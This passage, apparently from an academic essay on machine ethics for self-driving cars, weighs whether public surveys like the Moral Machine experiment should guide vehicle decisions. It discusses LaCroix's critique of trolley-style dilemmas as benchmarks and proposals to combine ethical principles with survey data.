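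The best defence of surveys is the earlier point that people who bear a risk they did not choose have a claim to be heard, as they do in setting speed limits. This defence does not assume that popular opinions are true. Its premise is moral, so the argument commits no fallacy, and the premise can have limits, so that a majority's wishes would carry no authority if they violated a minority's rights. The objection about slavery refutes the idea that a machine should copy whatever people prefer, but not this narrower claim.

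Surveys are also better evidence on some questions than on others. They help to establish how bad a harm is for the people who suffer it, because cyclists know from experience how frightening a close pass is, and passengers know how much a ten-minute delay bothers them. But respondents have no special knowledge of whether someone else's death makes the law less important.

### Dilemmas as tests

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) criticises the use of dilemmas as benchmarks, meaning standard tests with a score. If most people would spare the larger group, a car that does the same scores well. LaCroix objects that this measures agreement with a survey, not whether the car acts ethically. Three Moral Machine researchers helped propose a voting system that would use the experiment's data to automate such decisions, although one of them, Edmond Awad, has said the experiment was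 originally meant only to describe people's preferences.

According to LaCroix, the benchmarks are also based on a misunderstanding of what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a paper about abortion. Philosophers compare such cases to find which feature changes people's intuitions, and then try to explain why. Dilemmas are designed to have no clear solution, so they can't provide the correct answers a benchmark needs.

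An anti-realist, who thinks there are no objective moral facts, might reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this but thinks it misses the point, because researchers often present facts about opinion as though they were facts about ethics. This is a fair criticism of how researchers describe their results, but it does not show that they should avoid measuring acceptance, as long as they describe it as acceptance.

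LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answer goes too far, since a hard question can still have one. It also doesn't apply to easy cases. A car that lets someone die to avoid running a red light has failed a reasonable test, whatever the right answer to the trolley problem may be. Experiments that vary only the stakes come closer to the use of dilemmas that LaCroix recommends. If people change their minds when a bruise becomes a death, philosophers can try to explain why, and the explanation may or may not justify the change.

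### Combining public judgements with ethical theory

Kim and colleagues want ethical principles to set the conditions that an action must meet, and observation to establish whether it meets them. They use principles of generalisation, utility maximisation and respect for autonomy. For instance, a principle of autonomy might forbid a car from imposing a risk on people who would reject it. A survey of cyclists could then show whether they accept a given passing distance, but it could not overturn the principle. But people disagree about principles too, and Kim and colleagues do not set out to defend theirs in detail.

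Susan and Michael Anderson instead had a program infer general principles from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. Kim and colleagues object that experts often disagree and that their intuitions are not very different from anyone else's.

Public opinion could also have a narrower role. If the purpose of a traffic rule leaves a range of reasonable thresholds, a vote or survey is a legitimate way to pick one, but it could not establish the range. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* argues that even if everyone agreed that murder becomes right at 50 hostages, their agreement would be mysterious and would not be a reason to accept that threshold, because people must be able to question the morality of their own group.

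Voorhoeve defends limited aggregation by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Researchers could try something similar with survey participants whose weights seem to change with the stakes. They could show each participant that swapping two of their choices would save €1,200 without causing any further injury or violation, and ask whether they want to change their answers. A participant who no longer wants their weights to change with the stakes probably made a mistake the first time, but one who still does, and can explain why the violation is different when a life is at stake, gives the designer a reason for the change that the first survey could not provide.
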